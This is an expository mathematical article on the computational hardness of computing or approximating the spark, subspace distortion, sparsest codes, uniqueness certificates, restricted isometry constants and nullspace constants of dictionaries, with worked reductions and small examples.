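If the sparsest nonzero vector v in V has s nonzero entries, the sparsest nonzero matrix in the product has exactly s². The matrix with entries v_i v_j has this many. No nonzero matrix in the product has fewer, because it has a column with at least s nonzero entries, and each row containing one of those entries also has at least s. A gap between 1000 and 2000 therefore becomes one between one million and four million, which raises the ratio from two to four.

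A t-fold product raises the factor to about 2^t and the number of coordinates to p^t. A constant t is enough to reach any constant factor, so the matrices stay polynomial in size. If t is instead (log p)^c, the number of coordinates P = p^t has logarithm (log p)^(c+1), so the factor 2^t equals 2^((log P)^(c/(c+1))). A large c brings the exponent c/(c+1) close to 1, which gives the second row of the table. The matrix then has quasipolynomial size, which is why the stronger assumption is necessary.

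Tensor products could not have efficiently widened the gap in the exact hardness proof, where the ratio is only (s + 1)/s. Raising this ratio to 2 takes a product of about 0.7s copies of the matrix. If the matrix has p columns, the product has p^(0.7s), which is far too many for a polynomial-time reduction when s grows with the input.

### A measure that small perturbations do not upset

Counting nonzero entries is a fragile way to measure sparsity. The vector (1, 0, …, 0) with 1000 entries has one nonzero entry, but adding 10⁻⁹ to every entry gives it 1000. The l1-to-l2 distortion is a measure of sparsity that barely changes in such cases. For a nonzero vector x with p entries, it is

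Δ(x) = √p · ‖x‖₂ / ‖x‖₁,

where ‖x‖₂ is the length of x and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values. The distortion is 1 if all entries have the same absolute value, and it reaches its maximum, √p, if only one entry is nonzero. The distortion of a subspace is the largest value of Δ(x) for any nonzero x in it.

An upper bound on the distortion of D's kernel would certify a lower bound on the spark. If x has r nonzero entries, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖x‖₁ ≤ √r · ‖x‖₂. Hence Δ(x) ≥ √(p/r), which rearranges to r ≥ p/Δ(x)². If the kernel has distortion Δ, every nonzero vector in it therefore has at least p/Δ² nonzero entries, so

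spark(D) ≥ p/Δ².

For example, a dictionary with 1000 columns and a kernel of distortion 5 has spark at least 40, so all its 19-sparse codes are unique. In the four-column dictionary from the first section, the kernel consists of multiples of (0.6, 0.8, 0, −1). Its distortion is 2√2/2.4, or about 1.18, which gives a lower bound of 2.88 on the spark. The spark is a whole number, so the bound rounds up to 3, which is the exact value.

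A bound on the distortion also bounds the nullspace constant. The k largest absolute values in a vector x sum to at most √k · ‖x‖₂, so α_k ≤ Δ√(k/p). If k < p/(4Δ²), then α_k is below 1/2 and l1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. In the example with 1000 columns, it recovers every code with up to nine nonzero entries.

However, high distortion does not imply that the spark is small. If the kernel is spanned by one vector with a single large entry and many tiny nonzero ones, the bound is close to 1 even though the spark is p.

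### Distortion is also hard to approximate

The theorem about sparsest vectors does not show that distortion is hard to approximate. In its second case every kernel vector has many nonzero entries, but most of a vector's weight could still lie on a few of them.

*Inapproximability of ℓ1 → ℓ2 Subspace Distortion* (Bhattiprolu, 2026) separately proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate distortion within a factor of 2^((log p)^(1−ε)), for any fixed ε > 0, unless NP has randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithms. Earlier proofs of NP-hardness covered only factors that approach 1 as the dimension grows. Almost-polynomial factors were previously known to be hard only under the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about graphs.

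The proof starts from a theorem by Briët, Regev and Saket, who showed that it is NP-hard to tell whether a subspace contains a vector whose entries all have the same absolute value or stays a fixed distance away from all such vectors of unit length. Bhattiprolu constructs a random map that turns this difference into a difference in distortion. The map combines random samples of a vector's entries at many sample sizes.

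Samples of single entries easily detect a vector in which half the entries are zero and the rest are equal, but they almost always miss one large entry among thousands of zeros. Samples of half the entries often include that large entry, but they average out the differences in the first vector. Vectors between these extremes need intermediate sample sizes, so the map uses a range of sizes, each larger than the last by a fixed factor.

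This construction produces a gap of only 1 + 1/(log p)^c, for some constant c. Tensor products can widen the gap because distortion multiplies under them, but reaching even a factor of two takes about (log p)^c copies. The proof therefore needs the quasipolynomial assumption even for constant factors.

Bhattiprolu's paper is a November 2026 preprint that has not yet passed peer review. A reviewer for the 2026 Computational Complexity Conference found an oversight in an earlier version, which did not use sampling at every scale. The theorem about sparsest vectors is more firmly established, since it appeared at the peer-reviewed FOCS conference in 2025.

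If the preprint is correct, any fast method that computes upper bounds on distortion must overestimate it by an almost-polynomial factor for some dictionaries. Because the spark bound is p/Δ², where Δ is the distortion, this would shrink the certified spark by the square of that factor.

### What randomised reductions leave open

Both reductions use random matrices, so, as with the randomised proof about full spark, a fast approximation algorithm would not directly prove P = NP. Most complexity theorists expect that deterministic polynomial-time algorithms can solve every problem that randomised ones can, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, a fast approximation algorithm would imply P = NP after all. For now, the proofs that the spark is hard to approximate need a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which is enough to show that it is hard to compute exactly.

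Drawing R and then checking that it has the required properties would not solve the problem, because the check would require certifying a lower bound on the spark of R, namely that no nonzero vector in the kernel of R has far fewer than d nonzero entries.

*One-Sided-Error Parameterized Reductions for the Minimum Distance and Shortest Vector Problems* (Hirahara and Ogitsuka, 2026) describes a way to remove randomness from some reductions. It applies when the random choices can turn a "yes" into a "no" but never the reverse, and it relies on a standard but unproven assumption about the size of logic circuits. The reduction for real subspaces can err in both directions, so it does not meet this condition.

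For error-correcting codes, Bhattiprolu and colleagues avoid randomness by using an explicit code in place of a random matrix. This works because, over a finite field of q elements, any two linearly independent vectors in a code together have nonzero entries in at least 1 + 1/q times as many positions as the code's sparsest nonzero vector. There is no such guarantee over the real numbers.

Researchers have recently removed the randomness from hardness proofs for lattices too. A lattice is the set of whole-number combinations of given vectors. Ajtai proved in 1998 that finding its shortest nonzero vector is NP-hard under randomised reductions. Wan (2026) gave a deterministic proof in *NP-hardness of SVP in Euclidean Space*, which also covers approximation within any factor below √2, and extended it to every constant factor in *Euclidean SVP is deterministically NP-hard to approximate within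 any constant factor* (2026). Hirahara, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Parameterized Inapproximability of the Shortest Vector and Minimum Distance Problems*, proved deterministic hardness for codes and lattices when the parameter is the length or weight of the vector.

These lattice results do not carry over to the spark, because a reduction for real subspaces has to exclude every sparse vector, however large its entries, while a lattice reduction has to exclude only short integer vectors. Bhattiprolu and colleagues left open whether their reduction for real subspaces can be made deterministic. For distortion, Bhattiprolu expects that removing the randomness would not be very difficult, but the preprint does not do it.

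## How hard is it to find the sparsest representation, or to check that it is unique?

The spark describes all the sparse codes of a dictionary D, but an analyst usually wants the sparsest code of one data vector b. An algorithm that finds this code could also be used to compute the spark. The reduction adds a row to D with a 1 in one chosen column and zeros elsewhere, and sets b to zero except for a 1 in the new row. The solutions are then the kernel vectors of D whose entry for the chosen column is 1, so the sparsest of them gives the smallest dependent set that includes this column. The spark is the size of the smallest set found after repeating this for every column. Tillmann and Pfetsch describe this reduction and know of no easy one in the other direction.

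Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard because computing the spark is. A direct proof also exists and is much shorter than the clique reduction.

### Exact covers

The proof starts from the same NP-complete covering problem that Bernáth and Király used. Given 3k elements and a list of triples of them, the problem is to decide whether the list contains an exact cover, meaning k triples that together include every element exactly once.

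The list becomes a dictionary with one row for each element and one column for each triple. Each column has ones in the rows of its triple's three elements and zeros elsewhere. Let b be the vector of all ones. An exact cover gives a code for b with k nonzero entries, all equal to 1.

Conversely, if a combination of k columns equals b, their triples must cover all 3k rows, because every entry of b is nonzero. Since k triples can cover 3k rows only if they don't overlap, they form an exact cover. Fewer than k columns cannot cover every row. So b has a k-sparse code exactly when the list contains an exact cover. Dividing each column by √3 gives it unit length without changing how many columns a code needs.

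For example, take the elements 1 to 6 and the triples 123, 145, 246 and 356. Any two triples share an element, so there is no exact cover and no 2-sparse code. The sparsest code uses all four columns, each with coefficient ½, because every element lies in exactly two triples. If we add the triple 456, it forms an exact cover with 123, so the sparsest code then has two nonzero entries.

The dictionary contains only zeros and ones, so the difficulty does not come from large numbers. The problem also remains hard in arithmetic modulo 2. *Binary Affine Optimization with Nearly-Graphic Constraint Matrices* (2026) uses the same count modulo 2, where the selected triples must contain each element an odd number of times, and hence at least once. The problem is still hard when the coefficients must be non-negative, as they often must be in chemistry and audio applications. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization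 problems* (2019), Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues point out that the code from an exact cover is already non-negative, so the same proof applies.

### Noise and penalties

With noisy data, an exact representation is rarely the goal. Natarajan (1995), in *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems*, studied finding the code x with the fewest nonzero entries for which Dx lies within ε of b. This problem is still NP-hard, by the covering argument. If k triples miss an element, Dx has a 0 in that element's row where b has a 1, so Dx is at least 1 away from b. Therefore, for any ε below 1, a k-sparse code with Dx within ε of b must still come from an exact cover.

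Davis, Mallat and Avellaneda (1997) instead fixed the number of columns and minimised the distance. They also proved NP-hardness by a reduction from exact cover, as Nguyen and colleagues recount. Approximating the smallest distance within any factor is NP-hard too. When an exact cover exists, the smallest distance is zero, and any multiple of zero is still zero, so an approximation algorithm would have to find the cover.

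A third version minimises the squared distance plus a penalty λ for each nonzero entry. As with the spark, researchers claimed this problem was hard before they had a valid proof. Nguyen and colleagues found errors in two published arguments. One rescales the problem by a power of 2λ whose exponent is undefined when the penalty counts nonzero entries, and the other relies on a strict inequality that this penalty does not satisfy.

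They gave a new proof for λ below 3, again using exact covers. In their construction, each column can reduce the squared distance by at most 3, so with a larger penalty the best code is zero. They left λ ≥ 3 open, but rescaling b settles it. Multiplying b by c has the same effect on the best code's sparsity as dividing λ by c², so the problem is NP-hard for every fixed positive λ.

### Allowing more columns and more error

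Foster, Karloff and Thaler (2014) proved in *Variable Selection is Hard* that finding even an approximate sparse representation is computationally hard. Their result holds even if the algorithm may use more columns than the sparsest code and miss b by a substantial distance, and even if an exact k-sparse code is known to exist.

Their simplest proof replaces triples with sets of any size. For any fixed δ between 0 and 1, a theorem by Feige gives collections of p sets in which either k disjoint sets together contain every element or no selection of up to (1 − δ)k ln p sets does, and it is hard to tell which. In the second case, any combination of that many columns has a zero in at least one row, so its squared distance from b is at least 1. Stacking r copies of the matrix raises this lower bound to r. With enough copies, the squared distance exceeds n^(1−δ), where n is the number of rows in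 the stack.

For comparison, the code x = 0 has squared distance n. A polynomial-time algorithm therefore cannot always do noticeably better than x = 0, even if it may use nearly ln p times as many columns as necessary. For a dictionary with a million columns, ln p is about 14. Foster and colleagues note that, with a later theorem by Dinur and Steurer, this result holds assuming only P ≠ NP.

A greedy algorithm approximates the smallest set cover to within a logarithmic factor, so a reduction based only on whether sets cover all the elements cannot prove hardness for a factor much larger than that. But in a representation of b, the coefficients must also add up to 1 in each row. Foster and colleagues use this extra requirement with random sets, for which no short linear combination comes close to the all-ones vector unless it includes both a set and its complement. They obtain a hardness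 factor of 2^((log p)^(1−δ)), for any fixed δ > 0, assuming that NP has no randomised quasipolynomial-time algorithms. Amaldi and Kann had earlier obtained the same factor for exact representations.

These factors resemble those for the spark, but the logarithmic one rests on a weaker assumption than even the constant factors for the spark, whose proof uses a randomised reduction. The difference arises because the right-hand side is nonzero here. If a combination of columns equals the all-ones vector, those columns must include a nonzero entry in every row, so a sparse representation gives a small cover. The columns combined by a kernel vector need not cover every row. For example, two copies of the same triple are linearly dependent whether or not the list contains an exact cover. Bhattiprolu and colleagues observe that for codes and lattices, too, the versions with a nonzero target were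 proved hard early by standard methods, while proofs for the versions without one took decades.

The problem is easy when the coherence μ is below 1/(2k − 1), because l1-minimisation then finds every k-sparse code. There may be little room to relax this condition. *Sparse Approximation is Provably Hard under Coherent Dictionaries* (2017) proves that at a coherence of k^(−1+ε), for any fixed ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm that selects k columns can always come within a constant factor of the smallest error. This assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm solves Unique Games, a problem that many theorists conjecture to be NP-hard. If the coherence is only required to be below a fixed constant, however small, assuming P ≠ NP is enough to rule out every approximation factor that depends only on k.

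### How much time a search must take

For small k, one can solve a least-squares problem for every set of k columns, which takes about p^k steps. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan (2021), in *The Fine-Grained Hardness of Sparse Linear Regression*, argue that this is essentially the best possible for noisy data. For k ≥ 4, an algorithm taking p^(k−ε) steps, for any fixed ε > 0, would refute a conjecture about finding the lightest k-clique in a graph with weighted edges.

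In the reduction, each vertex becomes a column. Some rows force the code to select exactly k columns with coefficients close to 1. Each remaining row represents a pair of vertices. If an edge of weight w joins the pair, the row adds about w to the squared error when the code selects one vertex or neither, and about 9w when it selects both. Pairs without an edge are given a prohibitively large weight. The best code therefore selects the lightest k-clique.

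Without noise, a search can save a factor of p. Gupte and Vaikuntanathan cite an algorithm by Gupte and Lu that takes about p^(k−1) steps. One way to achieve this is to choose k − 2 columns, subtract from every other column its projection onto the span of these columns and b, and sort the results to find two that are exactly parallel, which avoids comparing every pair. With noise, the two are only nearly parallel, and sorting no longer suffices.

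Gupte and Lu also showed that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, the noiseless problem takes at least p^(ck) steps for some constant c > 0. OpenAI now claims to have refuted that hypothesis. The result about noisy data does not depend on it.

### Checking a code that someone supplies

Checking whether a known k-sparse code for b is the only one is no easier than finding such a code, because a simple construction turns any instance of the search problem into an instance of the checking problem.

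Let A be a matrix with n rows and p columns, let b be a nonzero vector, and suppose we want to know whether Ax = b has a k-sparse solution. Add k − 1 coordinates, which are zero in all the old columns, and then add k new columns:

- the k − 1 unit vectors for the new coordinates;
- the column (b, −1, …, −1), which has b in the old coordinates and −1 in each new one.

The new columns add up to (b, 0, …, 0), so this vector has a code with k nonzero entries, all equal to 1. We give this code to the verifier.

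Any k-sparse code for the same vector has some coefficient t, possibly zero, on the column (b, −1, …, −1). The new coordinates must be zero, so each of the k − 1 unit vectors also has coefficient t. If t is not zero, the new columns use all k nonzero entries, so the old columns contribute nothing. The old coordinates then give tb = b, so t = 1, and the code is the one we started with. If t is zero, the code uses only old columns and solves Ax = b.

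The supplied code is therefore the only k-sparse one exactly when Ax = b has no k-sparse solution. Rescaling the columns to unit length changes the coefficients but not which of them are zero. This makes it coNP-hard to decide whether a given k-sparse code is unique, and the problem is coNP-complete because a second k-sparse code is enough to disprove uniqueness.

For the triples in the earlier example, with k = 2, we add one coordinate and the columns (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1). Their sum is a 2-sparse code for (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0). This is the only 2-sparse code when the triples are 123, 145, 246 and 356. If we add the triple 456, the columns for 123 and 456 give a second one. In a large dictionary, the verifier would have to detect such a cover among millions of triples.

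Even a crude check of a supplied code is hard. In the hard instances from Feige's theorem, either k columns suffice or every solution has more than (1 − δ)k ln p nonzero entries. We can add enough columns to give the supplied code (1 − δ)k ln p nonzero entries, rounded down. The code is then either the unique sparsest one or has about ln p times as many nonzero entries as necessary. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always distinguish these two cases.

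Checking by brute force that one code is unique still takes less computation than checking all of them. For a 5-sparse code in a dictionary of 1000 columns, we need to examine about 8 × 10¹² sets of five columns, far fewer than the sets of ten that the spark condition involves.

### Certifying one code through the spark

Uniqueness is easy to prove for some codes. By the spark theorem, if the number of nonzero entries in a code is less than half of a known lower bound on the spark, the code is the unique sparsest representation, however it was found. *An Improved Lower Bound of The Spark With Application* (2012) uses such a bound to give a certificate of the same form as the one from coherence, with a different quantity in place of 1/μ.

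Such a certificate does not depend on b, so it cannot certify a unique code when other codes of the same size are not unique. An experiment by Jokar and Pfetsch, in *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Underdetermined Linear Equations*, shows how many unique codes this can leave out. Their dictionary combined the 16 coordinate vectors of a 16-dimensional space with the 16 columns of a scaled Hadamard matrix, which has orthogonal columns and entries of equal absolute value. A coherence bound for such pairs of bases guarantees that codes with up to three nonzero entries are unique.

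Jokar and Pfetsch generated three random codes for each number of nonzero entries and used an exact search to count the sparsest codes for the resulting data. Of the 33 codes with up to 11 nonzero entries, 32 were the unique sparsest code for their data. The exception had nine nonzero entries, and seven other codes for the same data were equally sparse. The bound certified nine of the 32 unique codes, and the exact search was needed to show that the other 23 were unique.

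### What a dual vector certifies

For l1-minimisation, a short proof is always available when the minimiser is unique. It takes the form of a vector y with n entries, which comes from the dual of the linear program. Suppose that the inner product of y with every column of D lies between −1 and 1. If x is any code for b, then

y·b = Σ xⱼ (y·dⱼ) ≤ Σ |xⱼ|,

so no code for b can have a sum of absolute values below y·b. A code whose sum equals y·b is therefore an l1-minimiser.

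To show that it is the only one, the verifier also checks that the columns the code uses are linearly independent and that the inner product of y with every unused column lies strictly between −1 and 1. A nonzero coefficient on an unused column would make the inequality strict, so any other code with the same sum could use only the same independent columns, which represent b in just one way. The whole check takes p inner products and one Gaussian elimination.

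*Recovery of a Sparse Integer Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2011) gives a geometric certificate for codes whose entries are all 0 or 1. Such a code is the unique solution of a suitable linear program exactly when some hyperplane that avoids the origin strictly separates the columns the code uses from the rest.

However, none of this proves that the code is the sparsest. Let D have five columns in three dimensions: the coordinate vectors e₁, e₂ and e₃, and two nearly parallel unit vectors, which to three decimal places are

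u = (0.754, −0.654, 0.050) and v = (0.654, −0.754, −0.050).

Let b = u − v = (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). This code for b has two nonzero entries, whose absolute values sum to 2. Another code, 0.1e₁ + 0.1e₂ + 0.1e₃, has three nonzero entries, which sum to 0.3. l1-minimisation returns the second code, and y = (1, 1, 1) certifies that its sum of absolute values is the smallest possible, because the inner products of y with the coordinate vectors are all 1, those with u and v are 0.15 and −0.15, and y·b is 0.3. The certificate does not prove that the code is the sparsest, since the first code has fewer nonzero entries.

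The code u − v is the unique sparsest one, because none of the five columns is a multiple of b and no other pair of columns can represent b. The dictionary is small enough that we can check the nine other pairs by hand. The spark does not certify uniqueness here, even though D has full spark, because the spark is 4 and the theorem covers only codes with fewer than two nonzero entries.

A dual vector gives a lower bound on the number of nonzero entries if the size of the coefficients is limited. If no coefficient exceeds Z in absolute value, the absolute values in a code with r nonzero entries sum to at most rZ, so r must be at least y·b/Z. In the example, if the coefficients may not exceed 0.1, every code needs at least 0.3/0.1 = 3 nonzero entries, and the l1-minimiser is the sparsest after all. If they may be as large as 1, the bound is only 0.3, which is uninformative. Domain knowledge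 may supply a useful Z, but Jokar and Pfetsch warn that general bounds derived from the matrix and data are impractically large.

The gap between the two claims also appears when the columns are not specially chosen. In the experiment with the Hadamard dictionary, l1-minimisation found the sparsest code in every trial with up to five nonzero entries. For one of the three random codes with six nonzero entries, it returned a code with 14. A verifier who knew only that this code minimised the sum of absolute values would have no reason to suspect that a code with eight fewer nonzero entries existed.

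## Is near-dependence easier to rule out than exact dependence?

The spark depends only on exact linear dependencies, and almost no matrix with n rows has one among n or fewer columns. A set of n columns is dependent only if its determinant is zero, and the determinant is a polynomial in the entries that is zero only on a set of volume zero. A matrix has finitely many sets of n columns, so if its entries come from a continuous distribution, it has full spark with probability one. The entries of a learned dictionary are not independent random numbers, but it would still be a coincidence if training made a few columns exactly dependent. The spark of a learned dictionary will therefore almost always be n + 1, so the hardness of computing it may seem irrelevant.

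However, that answer has little bearing on real data. In 1000 dimensions, a spark of 1001 makes every 500-sparse code unique, however similar some of the columns are. In three dimensions, the columns e₁, e₂, e₃ and (1, 1, 0) have spark 3, because the last is the sum of the first two. Changing the last column to (1, 1, 0.001) raises the spark to 4, the largest possible value. The vector (1, 1, 0.001) now has a code with one nonzero entry and no other code with fewer than three. But e₁ + e₂ misses it by only 0.001, so noise of that size makes the two codes indistinguishable. Some combination of e₁, e₂ and the new column has a length of only about 0.0006, even though its coefficients form a vector of length 1. Rounding the entries to two decimal places would bring the spark back to 3.

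The restricted isometry constant barely differs between the two dictionaries. If we scale the fourth column to unit length, δ₃ is 1 for the first and 0.99999975 for the second.

The constant δ_2k also bounds the effect of noise on the code. Suppose two k-sparse codes x and x′ both reproduce b to within a distance η. Then D(x − x′) has length at most 2η. Since x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, the distance between the two codes is at most 2η/√(1 − δ_2k). For η = 0.01 and δ_2k = 0.4, this bound is about 0.026, so the code is unique for practical purposes. With the same η and δ_2k = 0.99999975, the bound is 40.

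A certificate that δ_2k is well below 1 would therefore be more useful than a certificate of full spark. It might also seem easier to find, because it doesn't require determining whether some number is exactly zero.

### Rescaling a spark problem

Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues proved in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard* (2012) that it is NP-hard to decide whether δ_s is at most a given number δ. They used a reduction from the spark problem, and Tillmann and Pfetsch independently found essentially the same proof.

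The proof starts with an integer matrix and divides every entry by a number large enough that the scaled matrix does not lengthen any vector. This does not change which sets of columns are dependent, and it leaves only the lower bound in the definition of δ_s to check. If some set of at most s columns is dependent, δ_s is at least 1.

If no such set exists, we need to bound how close s columns can be to dependent. Before the division, the s × s Gram matrix of the columns' inner products has integer entries. Its determinant is a positive integer, so at least 1. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and the size of the entries limits how large each eigenvalue can be, so the smallest eigenvalue cannot be too close to zero. Since this eigenvalue is the smallest factor by which the columns can change a squared length, δ_s is at most 1 − ε for some ε that we can compute in advance.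 An algorithm that decided whether δ_s ≤ 1 − ε would therefore decide whether the spark is greater than s.

The weakness of this result is that ε is exponentially small. For the six-vertex wheel from the clique reduction, whose matrix has entries with more than 3000 digits, the proof would use a δ whose decimal expansion begins with more than 60,000 nines. No measurement could distinguish such a near-dependency from an exact one. Tillmann and Pfetsch point out that their proof does not cover values of δ small enough to guarantee recovery, such as 0.414.

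The problem belongs to coNP, although they also left this question open. A list of s columns that violate one of the two bounds proves that δ_s is greater than δ. Subtracting 1 − δ from each diagonal entry of their Gram matrix produces a negative eigenvalue exactly when the lower bound fails, and exact Gaussian elimination can detect this in polynomial time. A similar calculation checks the upper bound. The problem is therefore coNP-complete.

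### Cliques and the upper bound

Tillmann and Pfetsch gave a separate proof for the upper bound, which limits how much D can lengthen a sparse vector. Their proof uses sparse principal component analysis, a statistical method for finding a direction of large variation that involves only a few variables. This means maximising x·Hx, for a given symmetric matrix H, over unit vectors x with at most s nonzero entries.

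Let H be the matrix with a 1 for every pair of vertices joined by an edge and zeros elsewhere. Sparse principal component analysis maximizes xᵀHx over unit vectors x with at most s nonzero entries. For s = 5, the maximum is 4 if the graph has a 5-clique and at most about 3.65 if it doesn't. A similar gap exists for every s ≥ 2, so computing the maximum also decides whether the graph has an s-clique, which makes sparse principal component analysis NP-hard. To obtain a dictionary, Tillmann and Pfetsch add v² to each diagonal entry of H, where v is the number of vertices, and find a matrix whose Gram matrix is very close to the result. The entries stay small, so this time they are not the source of the difficulty.

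But these dictionaries all have very small restricted isometry constants, and the differences between them are too small to matter when choosing a dictionary. For a graph with 100 vertices, once the columns have unit length, δ₅ is about 0.0004 if there is a 5-clique and at most about 0.000365 otherwise.

### Weed's gap theorem

The two proofs find hard cases where δ is almost 1 or almost 0, while the thresholds for recovery lie in between. Weed (2018), in *Approximately Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, proved hardness for every δ between 0 and 1. For each δ, there are constants λ₁ and λ₂, both greater than 1, such that it is NP-hard to distinguish between these two cases:

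- δ_k is at most δ;
- δ_s is greater than λ₂δ, where s = k/λ₁.

Matrices in the second case fail even a weaker requirement, which allows more distortion and covers only sparser vectors. The problem is still hard if an algorithm may give any answer for matrices that fit neither case. Since the theorem covers every δ, proving a recovery theorem with a higher threshold does not avoid the hardness. Weed cites a result by Cai and Zhang that raises the threshold for δ_2k from 0.414 to about 0.707, but testing against the new threshold is also hard.

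The proof starts from 1-in-3 satisfiability. An instance consists of true-or-false variables and a set of clauses. Each clause names up to three variables and holds when exactly one of them is true. It is NP-hard to distinguish instances in which all the clauses can hold together from instances in which at least a fixed fraction of them must fail. This follows from the PCP theorem, the main tool for proving that approximation is hard.

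If we write 1 for true and 0 for false, each clause becomes a linear equation in which its variables add up to 1. Linear equations are easy to solve, but their solutions may be fractions. For example, the clauses {a, b}, {b, c} and {a, c} cannot all hold, yet a = b = c = ½ solves all three equations.

Weed uses the limit on nonzero entries to exclude such fractions. The matrix has three columns for each variable, so a vector of coefficients has a "true" entry, a "false" entry and a reference entry for each one. Its rows do four things:

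- They copy every true entry and every false entry.
- With a heavy weight, they measure how far the reference entries are from being equal.
- With a heavy weight, they measure how far each variable's true and false entries are from adding up to its reference entry.
- With a light weight, they measure how far the true entries in each clause are from adding up to a reference entry.

Suppose some assignment of the v variables satisfies every clause. The corresponding vector has a 1 in every reference entry and, for each variable, a 1 in either the true entry or the false entry, according to the assignment. It has 2v nonzero entries, so its squared length is 2v. Only the copying rows give nonzero results, so the matrix sends it to a vector of squared length v, half the original. If every assignment violates at least a fixed fraction of the clauses, the clause rows also add to the result, and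 the ratio of squared lengths for every assignment exceeds ½ by at least a constant.

The sparsity limit rules out the fractional solution of the three-clause example, which the matrix shrinks more than it shrinks any assignment. That solution sets every true and false entry to ½, so multiplication reduces its squared length from 3v/2 to v/2, a factor of ⅓. All 3v of its entries are nonzero, and the limit is only slightly above 2v. Most of Weed's proof shows that any vector within the limit that the matrix shrinks by a factor close to ½ must be close to a true-or-false assignment.

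This construction works for one value of δ very close to 1. To reach a smaller value δ′, Weed multiplies the matrix by √(δ′/δ) and appends an identity matrix multiplied by √(1 − δ′/δ). This multiplies every relative change in squared length by δ′/δ. Applying the same step to the rescaling proof would already show that the exact question is hard at every fixed δ. The satisfiability proof adds a gap that does not shrink as the matrices grow.

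The appended rows leave the matrix with more rows than columns, unlike the dictionaries of interest. To fix this, Weed replaces it with a square matrix and combines that with a wide matrix already known to have a small restricted isometry constant. The two occupy separate coordinates, so combining them does not make the problem easier.

The gap is constant but tiny. In the proof, λ₁ exceeds 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁰, so k and k/λ₁ round down to the same whole number unless k is at least about ten billion. The constant λ₂ is similarly close to 1. Weed did not try to optimise these constants but expects that even a more careful proof would leave them very close to 1. Assuming P ≠ NP, the theorem rules out approximating δ_k to arbitrary accuracy in polynomial time, but it leaves open the possibility of a fast algorithm that is always within 1 per cent.

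### Wider gaps from an unproved hypothesis

A much wider gap is also hard to detect if the small-set expansion hypothesis is true and P ≠ NP. *Computational Complexity of Certifying Restricted Isometry Property* (Natarajan and Wu, 2014) proves that, under these assumptions and for suitable k, no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish a matrix that changes the length of every k-sparse vector by at most 1 per cent from one that changes the length of some vector with at most k/100 nonzero entries by more than 99 per cent. The result also holds with any other constants, however extreme, in place of 1 per cent and 100.

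The hypothesis, due to Raghavendra and Steurer, is about graphs in which every vertex has d edges. The expansion of a set of k vertices is the number of edges leaving the set divided by dk, so a tightly knit set has low expansion. According to the hypothesis, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs that contain a small set with expansion near 0 from graphs in which every set of that size has expansion near 1.

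Natarajan and Wu turn the graph into a matrix with one unit-length column for each vertex. Two columns have inner product −1/d if an edge joins their vertices and 0 otherwise. Applying the matrix to a vector with ones for the vertices in a set and zeros elsewhere multiplies the vector's squared length by the set's expansion. For example, if d = 9 and ten vertices have edges only to each other, their expansion is 0 and their ten columns add up to zero. A set with expansion slightly above 0 gives a near-dependency.

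The proof must also show that if every small set expands well, the matrix preserves the length of every sparse vector, including vectors with unequal entries. Suppose the matrix multiplies the squared length of some sparse vector by λ < 1. Natarajan and Wu keep the vertices whose entries exceed a random threshold in absolute value, and show that some threshold gives a set with expansion at most √(λ(2 − λ)). For λ = 0.5, this is about 0.87, so not every small set can have expansion near 1. Cheeger's inequality, the standard bound of this kind, gives √(2λ) = 1, which rules nothing out.

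Koiran and Zouzias had earlier proved hardness for a gap between κ/2 and κ under assumptions about finding hidden cliques and dense subgraphs. Natarajan and Wu point out that the value of κ is unknown, so Koiran and Zouzias's result does not show that testing δ against 0.414 is hard.

Weed's theorem needs no such assumptions, but it does not replace the result for the wider gap, which still depends on the unproved small-set expansion hypothesis. Bhattiprolu mentions a recent claimed proof of the related unique games conjecture. Even if that proof is correct, it would not establish the small-set expansion hypothesis, which implies the unique games conjecture but is not known to follow from it.

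### The nullspace constant at one half

A verifier could instead test whether the nullspace constant α_k is below ½, which is true exactly when l1-minimisation recovers every k-sparse code. Tillmann and Pfetsch proved that computing α_k is NP-hard, using the fact that α_k = 1 exactly when some nonzero kernel vector has at most k nonzero entries. Deciding whether α_k < 1 is therefore as hard as deciding whether the spark is greater than k. However, recovery depends on whether α_k < ½, and they left the complexity of deciding that open.

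Later papers do not clearly settle this question. *Block-sparse Recovery of Semidefinite Systems and Generalized Null Space Conditions* (2019) describes checking the nullspace property as NP-hard, while *On the Hardness of the L1-L2 Regularization Problem* (2024) says only that verifying exact recovery conditions "could itself be NP-hard". There seems to be no published proof of hardness for the threshold ½, but it can be proved by a reduction from Max-Cut.

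A cut divides the vertices of a graph into two groups, and Max-Cut asks whether some division leaves at least t edges running between the groups. This problem is NP-complete. For a graph with v vertices and m edges, we construct a matrix whose kernel vectors begin with arbitrary numbers x₁, …, x_v, one for each vertex. Linear equations, whose coefficients form the matrix, fix the remaining entries:

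- For every pair of vertices, there are terms x_i + x_j and x_i − x_j.
- For every edge, there is another term (x_i + x_j)/2.

We multiply all these terms by a constant c and split each into 4v² + 1 equal entries, so that no single entry is large. Let k = v. The absolute values of the k largest entries of a kernel vector then add up to little more than |x₁| + … + |x_v|, so α_k < ½ means roughly that |x₁| + … + |x_v| is always smaller than the sum of the absolute values of the remaining entries.

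Suppose the absolute values of the x_i add up to v. For each pair, the absolute values of the two terms add up to twice the larger of |x_i| and |x_j|. Before we multiply by c, the pair terms therefore contribute at least v(v − 1), with equality only if every x_i is 1 or −1. These signs divide the vertices into two groups. An edge contributes 0 if it runs between the groups and 1 if it lies within one. Unequal absolute values can reduce the contribution of the edges, but they increase that of the pairs by at least as much. The smallest possible total is therefore c·v(v − 1) plus the number of edges that the best cut leaves within groups.

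If we set c = v/(v(v − 1) + m − t + ½), then α_k is greater than ½ when the graph has a cut of at least t edges and less than ½ otherwise. A triangle's largest cut has two edges, and its matrix has α₃ ≈ 0.52 for t = 2 and α₃ ≈ 0.48 for t = 3.

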